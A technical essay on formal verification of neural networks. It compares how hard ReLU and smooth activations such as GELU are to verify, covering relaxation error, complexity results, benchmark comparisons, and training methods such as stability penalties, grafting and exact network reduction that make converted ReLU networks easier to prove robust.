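When a verifier splits an unstable ReLU neuron into two cases, the neuron is exactly linear in each, while a smooth neuron only becomes closer to linear. How much this helps depends on the range of values the neuron can take. Published comparisons measure the benefit poorly because they change the tool, the training or the input region along with the activation.

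### What one split removes

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. The tightest convex region around ReLU's graph on this range is the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which has area 0.5. Splitting the range at zero replaces the triangle with two line segments, which have no area.

GELU's second derivative is φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive for |x| < √2, so GELU is convex on [−1, 1], and its tightest convex enclosure there is the region between the curve and the straight line joining its endpoints. The line's integral is 0.683 and the curve's is 0.242, so the enclosure has an area of 0.441. Splitting the range at zero gives two enclosures, each with an area of 0.050.

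The table gives the total area when the range is divided into equal pieces.

| Pieces | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Doubling the number of pieces cuts the smooth activations' area to about a quarter, but the number of cases multiplies across neurons. Ten ReLU neurons that each need one split give at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, while ten GELU neurons that each need four pieces give up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

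Many verifiers use a looser enclosure, with one straight line above the curve and one below. On the same range, the best pair of lines encloses an area of 1 for ReLU and 0.68 for GELU. Splitting the range at zero reduces the area to 0 for ReLU and 0.15 for GELU. Shi and colleagues choose split points to minimise this area.

Over a narrow range, GELU has a smaller error than ReLU before any splitting, and the relative difference grows as the range narrows. For a range from −a to a, ReLU's convex enclosure has area a²/2, while GELU's is roughly 0.53a³ when a is small. At a = 0.1 these are 0.005 and 0.0005, so a proof might need to split the ReLU neuron but not the GELU one. Over a wide range GELU looks much like ReLU, and one split removes most of the enclosure's area. Between −3 and 3, it cuts GELU's area from about 5.1 to 0.6.

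ReLU's other advantage is that a stable neuron has no relaxation error even before a split. GELU's relaxation still has an area of 0.050 between 0 and 1, even though the pre-activation never changes sign there. Which network is harder to verify overall depends on how many neurons are stable, how wide the pre-activation ranges of the others are, and how much error the proof allows.

### Worst-case complexity

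For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If one exists, there is one whose coordinates are reasonably short fractions, so it can be checked quickly by running the network. No known algorithm finds a counterexample quickly in every case.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four neurons. The proof builds deep, narrow networks that simulate a computer program step by step, so the difficulty comes from depth. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, and the case of two neurons per layer is open.

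They also consider a network that takes its own output as its next input, which is a simple model of a controller that acts repeatedly. No algorithm can always decide whether such a network ever reaches a given region if the number of steps is unlimited, even when the network has only four ReLU neurons per layer. Verification of a ReLU controller is therefore guaranteed to finish eventually for a fixed number of decisions, but not for unlimited operation.

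For smooth activations, it is unknown whether any algorithm can always solve the exact verification problem. Bournez and colleagues write that decidability "rests on contested hypotheses", one of which is Schanuel's conjecture in number theory. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that, if the conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. That would cover sigmoid, tanh and SiLU. GELU also contains the normal distribution function Φ, an integral of an exponential, so their theorem doesn't cover it directly.

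Allowing a small error makes ReLU and smooth networks much more similar in how hard they are to verify. Suppose the verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete for networks with up to six neurons per layer, whether they use ReLU, GELU, SiLU, sigmoid or tanh.

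The hardness proof converts a ReLU network into a smooth one, the reverse of relufication. It starts with a hard-to-verify ReLU network that has four neurons per layer and updates one value at a time. Two smooth neurons approximate each ReLU, and four more carry the current values forward. The total error stays within a quarter of the tolerance, so a fast verifier for the smooth network would also solve the original ReLU problem quickly.

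Converting a smooth network to ReLU doesn't move verification into an easier complexity class when a tolerance is allowed. The theoretical benefit of converting is that verification is guaranteed to give an answer even without a tolerance. These results concern specially constructed networks and don't predict how long a verifier takes on a trained one. Bournez and colleagues also leave open how the difficulty depends on the number of unstable neurons, and whether their result extends to softmax and attention.

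### Barrier functions with three activations

In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) trained the same small architecture with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. A control barrier function b(x) assigns a number to each state of a system, such as an aircraft's position and heading, and the system should never leave the set of states where b(x) ≥ 0. Verification must prove that this set contains no unsafe state, and that at every point on its boundary some allowed control keeps the system inside.

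A ReLU barrier function b is linear on each piece, so its slope is constant there. Zhang and colleagues divide the state space into small cubes and discard those where b can't be zero. They then list the combinations of on and off neurons that occur along the boundary and solve a small optimisation problem for each combination. The first two rows of the table are for networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

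| System | State variables | Linear pieces on the boundary | ReLU | Sigmoid and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test system | 2 | 58 | 15 seconds | over 3 hours |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 1,324 | 274 seconds | over 3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours | no time reported |

The comparison changes the tool as well as the activation. Zhang and colleagues used their own method for ReLU and two general-purpose solvers, dReal and Z3, for sigmoid and tanh. In their other experiments, the same solvers also ran out of time on the ReLU versions, after three hours for Darboux and six for the aircraft. The times therefore show what a method designed for ReLU can do, but not whether a ReLU network is easier for any given tool.

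On tiny networks, the general solver, dReal, was about as fast as the specialised method. For a Darboux network with one layer of 20 ReLU neurons, dReal took 0.36 seconds and the specialised method took 0.43. With 64 neurons, dReal ran for more than three hours, while the specialised method took two seconds. The specialised method could also verify a layer of 1,024 neurons in under two minutes.

The three activations also produced different barrier functions. For the aircraft, the set marked as safe had a volume of 4.99 with ReLU, 3.50 with tanh and 2.17 with sigmoid. The spacecraft's tanh function was unsafe, so it could not be proved safe.

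ReLU also creates some extra work for the verifier, because a barrier function can fail at a kink even if it holds everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues give the example b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond. The control in their system moves the state only sideways, and on the diamond's sloping edges a strong enough push keeps the state inside. At the top corner, the state is moving upwards and no sideways push can stop it from leaving. The verifier therefore has to check every place where linear pieces meet, which a smooth function wouldn't require.

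Conversion could still help someone with a tanh barrier function that the general solvers can't verify. They could train a ReLU version and apply the specialised method to it. The ReLU version wouldn't have to match the original, as long as it was itself a valid barrier function.

### A ReLU and a sigmoid network in one benchmark

The 2021 annual verification competition included a benchmark designed to compare activations. It used a ReLU network and a sigmoid network, both trained in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits. Tools had five minutes to prove that an image's label stayed the same under small pixel changes. The benchmark included 36 images for each network.

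| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 60 | 1 |
| VeriNet | 48 | 1 |
| ERAN | 46 | 1 |
| OVAL | 21 | 0 |
| Marabou | 19 | 0 |

The published totals combine the two networks, which limits the comparison between them but still allows some deductions. OVAL accepted only ReLU activations, so all 21 of its proofs must be for the ReLU network. α,β-CROWN settled 61 of the 72 cases, so at least 25 of them involved the sigmoid network. α,β-CROWN, the best tool for smooth activations, therefore settled more sigmoid cases than OVAL, a specialised ReLU tool, settled ReLU cases.

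Shi and colleagues later tested a sigmoid network with the same dimensions and limit on pixel changes. Without branching, α,β-CROWN verified 81 of 100 images. At that rate, it would have settled about 29 of the competition's 36 sigmoid cases, so about 32 of the cases it settled would have been ReLU. This suggests that the two networks were about equally hard for α,β-CROWN, though the estimate depends on the images and tool versions being similar.

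Even separate totals wouldn't have isolated the effect of the activation function, because two other differences made the ReLU cases harder. The ReLU network had eight hidden layers of 200 neurons and the sigmoid network had six. The largest allowed pixel change was 0.015 for ReLU and 0.012 for sigmoid.

### Branching on GELU

In 2021 α,β-CROWN could compute bounds for smooth networks but could branch only on ReLUs. GenBaB can branch on other activations too. Shi and colleagues tested it on fully connected GELU networks for CIFAR-10, using a separate set of 100 images for each network. They allowed pixel changes of up to 1/255 and kept this bound, the time limit and the filter for hard images the same as in their vision-transformer tests.

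| GELU network | No branching | Basic branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 neurons | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| 4 layers of 200 neurons | 33 | 54 | 65 |
| 4 layers of 500 neurons | 27 | 39 | 39 |

Basic branching chooses which neuron to split with a rule adapted from ReLU networks, and always splits the neuron's range in the middle. GenBaB estimates more carefully how much each split would improve the final bound, and looks up a better split point. On the smallest network, choosing neurons better added 10 proofs and choosing split points better added 8. On the largest network, the two changes together added none.

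So branching helps a lot even though no split makes GELU linear. This fits the area calculation, in which a single split removes more than three quarters of the error on a range from −1 to 1. Adding split points also takes little time, since GenBaB prepares its table for GELU in 82 seconds and can reuse it for every image.

GELU was also the easiest of the four smooth activations tested. For networks with four layers of 100 neurons, GenBaB proved 82 cases with GELU, 60 with sine, 58 with sigmoid and 49 with tanh. This ranking is rough because the images differed between networks.

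Branching helped much less when larger input changes were allowed. It raised the number of proofs for the smallest GELU network from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. Wider input ranges leave more error in each neuron, and the verifier runs out of time before it has split enough neurons. Branching on ReLU networks can run into the same problem, so these numbers don't show that GELU is worse.

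Branching also fails if the initial bounds are too loose. On two of eight sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits, it added no proofs, although about 30 of the 100 images were still undecided for each network. Shi and colleagues suggest that these networks were difficult because they were not trained for robustness. On a GELU ResNet that was trained for robustness, branching raised the number of proofs from 24 to 74.

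They didn't train ReLU versions of these GELU networks. Their one experiment on an ordinary ReLU classifier compared rules for choosing neurons, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from GELU. However, a leading verifier can now branch on a GELU network without first converting it to ReLU.

### Which tools still need ReLU

Seven tools appear in the ranking by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Two have guarantees that depend on ReLU:

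- PyRAT, which came third, also accepts functions such as sigmoid and softmax, and its proofs about them are valid. But it is complete only for ReLU networks, where it always reaches an answer if it has enough time.
- nnenum, which came sixth, is a complete verifier designed for ReLU networks.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, used GenBaB for general nonlinear functions and could also pass smaller problems to a mixed-integer solver. SobolBox, which came last, treats the network as a black box and samples inputs. It accepts any activation, but its report that a property holds is not a proof.

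A tool's overall score is the sum of its scores on all the benchmarks, so a specialised ReLU tool can rank low overall and still be excellent at its own task. In 2021, nnenum came eighth overall but first on the collision-avoidance networks, where it settled 185 of 186 cases with under two minutes for each. Four years earlier, Reluplex had needed hours for many of these properties and had timed out on some. Converting a network to a small ReLU network makes these faster tools available for it.

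The competition provides little evidence about the activations that language models use. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks, four with sigmoid among their functions and none with GELU or SiLU.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to run a verifier on both a smooth network and its ReLU conversion, with accuracy and robustness matched. The evidence that conversion makes a network easier to verify is therefore only indirect.

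The experiment would need few resources. A researcher could take one of the small GELU classifiers that Shi and colleagues verified, make two copies, and replace GELU with ReLU in one of them. The researcher would then train both copies further on the same data with the same settings. Before verification, the copies should have similar accuracy on ordinary images and on images altered by an attack. Otherwise, one copy might be easier to verify only because its score for the correct class exceeds the other scores by a wider margin.

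The next step is to run a tool that can branch on both activations, such as α,β-CROWN, on each copy with the same time limit. This would measure the effect of the activation. Running nnenum on the ReLU copy as well would measure the benefit of using a specialised tool. The barrier-function results show that these two benefits are easy to confuse.

Both copies should be tested on the same images. Shi and colleagues filtered each network's images separately, removing those that basic bounds could already verify. That makes sense for testing a branching method, but it would bias this comparison. If GELU's tighter initial bounds made many images easy to verify, the filter would remove the cases where GELU did better. A fair test would keep every image that both copies classify correctly and that an attack fails to make either one misclassify.

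The comparison would also need more than 100 images. If a verifier proves about half of 100 cases, the count has a standard error of 5, so a difference of several proofs between the copies could be due to chance. Several training runs would show whether the result is specific to one run. Recording the numbers of unstable neurons and subproblems would help explain any difference.

The area calculation suggests that whether ReLU or GELU is easier to verify will depend on the size of the input region. For very small input changes, GELU might do better because its initial enclosure is tighter. ReLU should improve relative to GELU as the ranges widen, provided the verifier has time to split most of the unstable neurons. If the changes are too large for the verifier to get close to a proof for either copy, the activation would make little difference.

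### The scale gap

Even if ReLU clearly won in that experiment, the result would only cover networks far smaller than a language model. The table compares networks from the 2025 competition with some of the converted language models. The fact that a network was used in the competition doesn't mean that any tool proved or disproved all of its properties.

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 |
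| Collision-avoidance network | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | up to 76,000 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | up to 3.8 million |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million |
| Llama 7B and Falcon 7B, converted | about 7 billion |
| Mixtral, converted | 47 billion |

The converted Llama has about 50 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, and about 90,000 times as many as the vision transformers, which are closer to it in design. Those transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier.

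However, a network with fewer parameters can compute more activations. VGG-16 uses the same weights at many positions in an image, so it computes about 13.6 million ReLUs per image. Llama 7B has 32 layers with 11,008 gated neurons each, or about 352,000 per token. It would need a text of about 39 tokens to reach VGG-16's total.

The input region matters at least as much. Some VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which should leave most neurons stable, while others allow all 150,528 pixel values to change. A language model has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change, because its inputs are discrete tokens and a box around a token's internal vector contains mostly points that don't correspond to any text.

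Methods that list a ReLU network's linear pieces soon become slow, even for tiny networks. When Zhang and colleagues widened both hidden layers of an aircraft's barrier function from 32 neurons to 64 each, verification time rose from under five minutes to more than three hours. Branch and bound avoids listing every piece, but its worst-case running time is also exponential.

The sentence classifier is the closest the competition comes to language. Its input is 30 numbers that summarize a sentence, so a proof about it covers the small network that processes those numbers but not the program that computes them from the sentence.

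A single feed-forward layer from the converted Falcon is a more realistic target than the whole model. It is piecewise linear and has about 165 million parameters, only slightly more than VGG-16. A verifier could in principle prove bounds on the layer's output for a box of input vectors. To use those bounds to prove something about the text Falcon generates, the verifier would also have to analyse attention and normalisation across all 32 layers.

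## Training the converted network to be easier to verify

Relufication and distillation both end in a training run, which the developer can use to make the network easier for an exact verifier to check. Extra terms in the loss can reduce the number of unstable neurons and tighten the bounds on those that remain. After training, the developer can remove neurons that never change state. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on small networks that used ReLU from the start, so it is an inference that the methods also help converted networks.

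### Robustness sets the ceiling

A verifier can only prove properties that are true. If a permitted change to an image makes the network give the wrong label, that change is a counterexample, and no choice of activation can make the property provable. Networks trained in the ordinary way often have such counterexamples even when the permitted changes are too small to see.

Adversarial training removes many of them. An attack alters each batch of training images within the allowed range to raise the loss, and the network trains on the altered images. In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a four-layer convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10. It classified 80.0% of test images correctly, or 62.2% when an attack could change every pixel by up to 2/255. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 37.4% of test images. Making the network easier to verify can bring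 that figure closer to 62.2%, but raising the 62.2% itself requires a more robust network.

Adversarial training also helps a little with stability. For a linear function, training against the worst change within a box lowers ‖w‖₁, the same quantity that determines how far a neuron's pre-activation can move. Xiao and colleagues made this argument for linear networks and also found sparser weights in nonlinear ones.

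The conversion experiments described earlier report accuracy only on ordinary inputs, so a loss of robustness would not show up in their scores. Fine-tuning a robust smooth network on ordinary inputs could restore its accuracy and still leave it less robust, so fine-tuning on attacked inputs would be safer.

### The stability penalty

To make more neurons stable, Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds l and u on every neuron's pre-activation during training, using interval arithmetic over the box around each training image. They then add this term to the loss for each neuron, multiplied by a small constant:

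−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative when the bounds have opposite signs and positive when they have the same sign, so the penalty is lower for stable neurons. For a neuron whose pre-activation ranges from −0.8 to 0.2, the product is −0.16 and the penalty is −0.69. If the range is −1.1 to −0.1, the product is 0.11 and the penalty falls to −0.80.

If both bounds rise by a small amount t, the penalty changes in proportion to −(l + u)·t, so training pushes a neuron's range toward the side of zero where most of it already lies. Most pre-activations in a converted network are negative, so the penalty should mainly make neurons permanently inactive and produce more zeros, though nobody has measured this.

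Because interval arithmetic overestimates the ranges, the penalty also acts on some neurons that are already stable.

Xiao and colleagues combined the penalty with three simpler methods on a small digit classifier, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1. They added an L1 penalty on the weights, set weights smaller than 0.001 to zero, and pruned nearly constant ReLUs as described earlier. Each row of the table adds one method to those above it.

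| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Average solving time | Proved accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 19.0% | 99.17% |
| + L1 penalty on weights | 505 | 22.0 s | 82.2% | 99.00% |
| + small weights removed | 503 | 11.7 s | 89.1% | 98.99% |
| + nearly constant ReLUs removed | 278 | 6.4 s | 91.6% | 98.94% |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.49 s | 94.3% | 98.68% |

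The mixed-integer programming verifier was limited to an hour per image for the first network and two minutes for the others, so the first solving time is not directly comparable with the rest. The L1 penalty still clearly helped, since the verifier verified four times as many images with a thirtieth of the time limit.

Removing small weights halved the solving time while barely changing the number of unstable neurons. Sparse weights evidently also help by leaving fewer terms in the linear constraints, a benefit that doesn't depend on ReLU's kink.

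The stability penalty then made solving 13 times faster. In the other settings, Xiao and colleagues compared networks that used all the simpler methods, with and without the penalty.

| Images and largest pixel change | Unstable ReLUs | Solving time | Proved accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 86.5 → 89.8% | 98.4 → 98.1% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 78.0 → 80.7% | 97.8 → 97.3% |
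| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 45.5 → 45.9% | 64.6 → 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 7.1 → 20.3% | 50.7 → 40.5% |

On digits, verification was 4 to 13 times faster, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. A stronger penalty made verification 65 times faster than no penalty, but lowered accuracy by one point.

In the last row, the penalty tripled the proved accuracy, but it may have made the network less robust while making its remaining robustness easier to prove. Without the penalty, the classifier got 31.3% of images right under attack, so far more images may have been robust than the 7.1% that the verifier could prove. With the penalty, the verifier found counterexamples showing that at most 22.7% were robust.

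Network size also remained an obstacle to verification. At a pixel change of 0.3, a larger digit classifier trained with the penalty was slightly more accurate under attack than the small one (93.3% against 92.1%). But the verifier ran out of time more often on the larger network, and proved accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 80.7% for the small one.

On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues added the stability penalty only for the last 20% of training, and doing the same on digits made no significant difference to the results. The penalty evidently isn't needed from the start of training, so it might also work when fine-tuning a converted network.

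### Penalising distance or width

The tanh penalty works poorly when a neuron's range is wide. For a range of −3 to 3, the product of the bounds is −9, where the slope of tanh is less than a millionth of its maximum. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on the neurons that most need to change. This problem is more likely in deep networks because interval bounds widen from layer to layer.

*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) tests two alternative penalties. The first penalises each unnstable neuron's distance to the nearer stable state, which is the smaller of −l and u, and its slope doesn't shrink as the range from l to u widens. The second penalises the width u − l for every neuron, so it also tightens the verifier's relaxation of neurons that stay unstable.

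The networks learned smooth functions of two inputs, and a mixed-integer solver searched for the smallest output over the whole input range, which is the same calculation as proving a lower bound on the output. Without a penalty, all 75 neurons of a three-layer network were unstable, and for five-layer networks the solver regularly exceeded its 30-minute limit. On the two simpler functions, a moderate width penalty left 32 to 43 of the 75 neurons unstable and cut most solving times to under a second. The largest speedups were about ten-thousandfold.

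At that strength, the penalty did not change the average test error of the three-layer networks but raised the error of the five-layer networks by 75%. The distance penalty gave similar speedups. Tsay found the tanh penalty consistently less effective than the distance penalty and suggests that the tanh penalty's weak gradient is the reason. Training with either new penalty typically took 1.5 to 2 times as long.

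These experiments come closest to distillation with a verification penalty, because a ReLU network learns to imitate a smooth target. But the target is a short formula, and a trained GELU network with thousands of inputs would be much harder to imitate.

A stability penalty is a reason to convert to ReLU, because only ReLU neurons become linear when their sign is fixed. A width penalty narrows the ranges, which helps smooth networks too, so it is not a reason to convert. By the area formulas for small ranges given earlier, halving a range cuts ReLU's relaxation error to a quarter and GELU's to about an eighth.

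### Replacing unstable neurons with straight lines

Instead of persuading a neuron to stay on one side of zero, a developer can replace its ReLU with a linear function a·x + b. The verifier then has nothing to split. Chen and colleagues call this grafting and apply it to networks that have already finished adversarial training:

1. Rank the neurons by the number of images on which they are unstable.
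2. Rank them again by importance, measured by the size of the gradient at their output.
3. Replace neurons that rank high for instability and low for importance.
4. Fine-tune the whole network for 100 epochs, including a separate a and b for each replaced neuron.

The table shows results for digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. α,β-CROWN ran for up to five minutes per image.

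| Network | Neurons replaced | Unstable neurons | Proved accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 layers | none | 31.3% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Digits, 7 layers | 50% | 5.9% | 82.3% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | none | 15.9% | 37.4% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 30% | 7.2% | 49.0% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 50% | 5.4% | 50.4% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 80% | 1.9% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
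| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | none | 17.8% | 1.3% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 50% | 4.3% | 39.1% | 62.2% |

Replacing 80% of the neurons in the four-layer network made it the easiest to verify, but the verifier proved fewer inputs robust than when 50% were replaced. Accuracy under attack had fallen to 48.3%, and the verifier proved robustness for nearly all the inputs that still withstood the attack. Removing nonlinearity makes robustness easier to prove, but beyond some point it also makes the network less robust.

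Choosing the right neurons to replace matters more than using a trainable line to replace them. On digits, replacing a random half of the neurons gave only 12.0% proved accuracy. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, replacing the same kind of neurons with zero instead of a trainable line gave 48.4%, a drop of two points.

Grafting also works alongside the methods of Xiao and colleagues. Adding their stability penalty to the four-layer network with half its neurons replaced raised proved accuracy from 50.4% to 51.9% and test accuracy from 74.1% to 76.0%. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why grafting helps. Replacing the unstable ReLUs that cause most of the relaxation error lowers a bound on how fast the output can change near the input, and lowers it more than replacing random ReLUs does.

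A smooth neuron can be replaced with a line just as easily. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small sigmoid classifier, but proved accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 39.5%. They attribute the small gain to verifiers' limited support for sigmoid at the time. The remaining neurons kept their sigmoids, so this was not a conversion to ReLU. But the experiment suggests a shortcut for GELU networks, which is to replace the important neurons with ReLU and the dispensable ones directly with lines. No one appears to have published a test of it.

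### Removing stable neurons exactly

Grafting changes the function the network computes. After training, a developer can also shrink the network without changing its output anywhere in the region being verified. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) call the result a REDNet in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five ReLU neurons and two outputs. Bounds show that one neuron is always off, three are always on and one is undecided. The always-off neuron contributes nothing, so they delete it. The three that are always on are linear, and together they contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the other. Two new neurons can replace them by computing these sums directly. The first sum can be as low as −1, so its neuron gets an extra bias of 1 to keep it always on, and the output layer subtracts that 1. The hidden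 layer now has three neurons instead of five.

The method can likewise replace any number of always-on neurons in a layer with one for each neuron in the next layer. It works backwards from the last hidden layer, because a classifier with ten outputs needs at most ten such neurons there.

Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer neurons on average and 95 times fewer in the best case. Judging by the published counts, the seven classifiers without robust training shrank by a factor of about 4 on average, and the five with adversarial or certified training by about 20. The robust classifiers were also mostly larger, so training may not explain all of the difference. Still, a network converted without robust training will probably shrink by a factor of only about 4.

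Verification sped up much less than the networks shrank. α,β-CROWN ran 1.5 times faster on average and proved 11 more properties. Even on a network that shrank from 286,820 neurons to about 7,200, it ran only 2.5 times faster. This is probably because α,β-CROWN never branches on stable neurons, so removing them saves only time spent computing bounds.

A proof about the reduced network also holds for the full one, but only for that input region. Another image needs a new reduction, which took less than four seconds on every network tested. Unlike the reduction by Ladner and Althoff, this one adds no error, which is an advantage of converting to ReLU.

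### Finding stability during the search

Some verifiers find additional stable neurons in a finished network without reducing its accuracy. NeuralSAT fixes neurons as on or off one at a time. When its bounds rule out a counterexample for the choices made so far, it records a rule that prevents the same conflict elsewhere in the search.

VeriStable, Duong and colleagues' extension of NeuralSAT, also looks for neurons that these choices have made stable. It picks up to 64 undecided neurons with a bound close to zero and tightens their bounds with an optimisation solver.

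On 51 hard digit-recognition problems with a 15-minute limit each, NeuralSAT solved 4. It solved 6 with the stability check added, 14 with parallel branch exploration instead, and 38 with both. Restarting unpromising searches as well raised the total to 48. The stability check is therefore most useful when the verifier can quickly explore the smaller search tree that the check leaves.

VeriStable accepts only networks with ReLU or similar piecewise-linear activations, so a GELU network would have to be converted first.

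### The cost in accuracy

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy far more than replacing its activation does. The image classifiers that Shvetsov and colleagues converted lost at most one point. On CIFAR-10, the stability penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for small pixel changes and 10 points for larger ones. Grafting half the neurons lowered accuracy by 6 to 28 points, depending on the network. These reductions are in addition to any loss from adversarial training.

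Certified training, the main alternative, computes guaranteed bounds on the output during training and minimises the worst loss those bounds allow, so the network adapts to the bounding method. Chen and colleagues compared it with grafting on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Certified training reached 58.0% test accuracy and 47.6% proved accuracy after 16 hours, while adversarial training followed by grafting reached 74.1% and 50.4% after just over one hour.

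For larger pixel changes, the older results favour certified training. At roughly 8/255, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 certified classifier with 54.2% test accuracy and 35.2% proved accuracy, compared with 40.5% and 20.3% for their own. All these figures are from 2018 and 2022, and current methods may lose less accuracy.

The loss of accuracy could be much smaller for a controller with a few inputs. In Tsay's experiments, mild penalties often lowered the test error. CIFAR-10 classifiers seem to need many unstable neurons to separate their classes, but a simple control rule may not.

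### A combined procedure

None of these methods has a published test on a network converted from GELU or SiLU.

| Method | Changes the network's outputs? | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Stability penalty, sparse weights | yes | classifiers trained with ReLU from the start |
| Distance and width penalties | yes | ReLU networks fitted to smooth formulas |
| Replacing neurons with lines | yes | trained ReLU classifiers and one sigmoid classifier |
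| Exact reduction | not within the region | ReLU classifiers |
| Stability checks during the search | no | ReLU classifiers and collision-avoidance networks |

The following procedure combines them. It is a proposal, and no source has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Convert.** Choose a network whose other layers are already piecewise linear, replace its activations with ReLU and correct the biases. If it is too large for the verifier, distil it into a smaller ReLU student instead.
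2. **Restore accuracy and robustness.** Fine-tune on attacked inputs, with changes as large as those in the properties to be proved. Matching the original network's outputs at the same time should limit how far the two drift apart.
3. **Add the penalties.** Once accuracy has recovered, add an L1 penalty on the weights and a stability penalty, and raise both gradually. If interval bounds are very wide, use the distance penalty, since the tanh version would have almost no gradient.
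4. **Simplify.** Set tiny weights to zero. If too many neurons are still unstable, replace the least important of them with lines and fine-tune again.
5. **Freeze the weights and attack the network.** Any counterexample found here saves the verifier from working on a false property.
6. **Reduce and verify.** For each remaining property, remove the stable neurons exactly and run the verifier on the result.

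The third step will probably need much more training than plain conversion, because a stability penalty works by moving pre-activations or narrowing their ranges. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning restored accuracy while leaving the distribution of pre-activations almost unchanged. Shvetsov and colleagues converted their classifiers in one epoch, whereas Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs after grafting.

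A developer can check early whether the penalties are working by counting unstable neurons after steps 1, 2 and 3, using the same images and bounding method each time. If the count barely falls, or accuracy under attack falls with it, longer verification runs are unlikely to help. Any fine-tuning after verification means verifying the network again.
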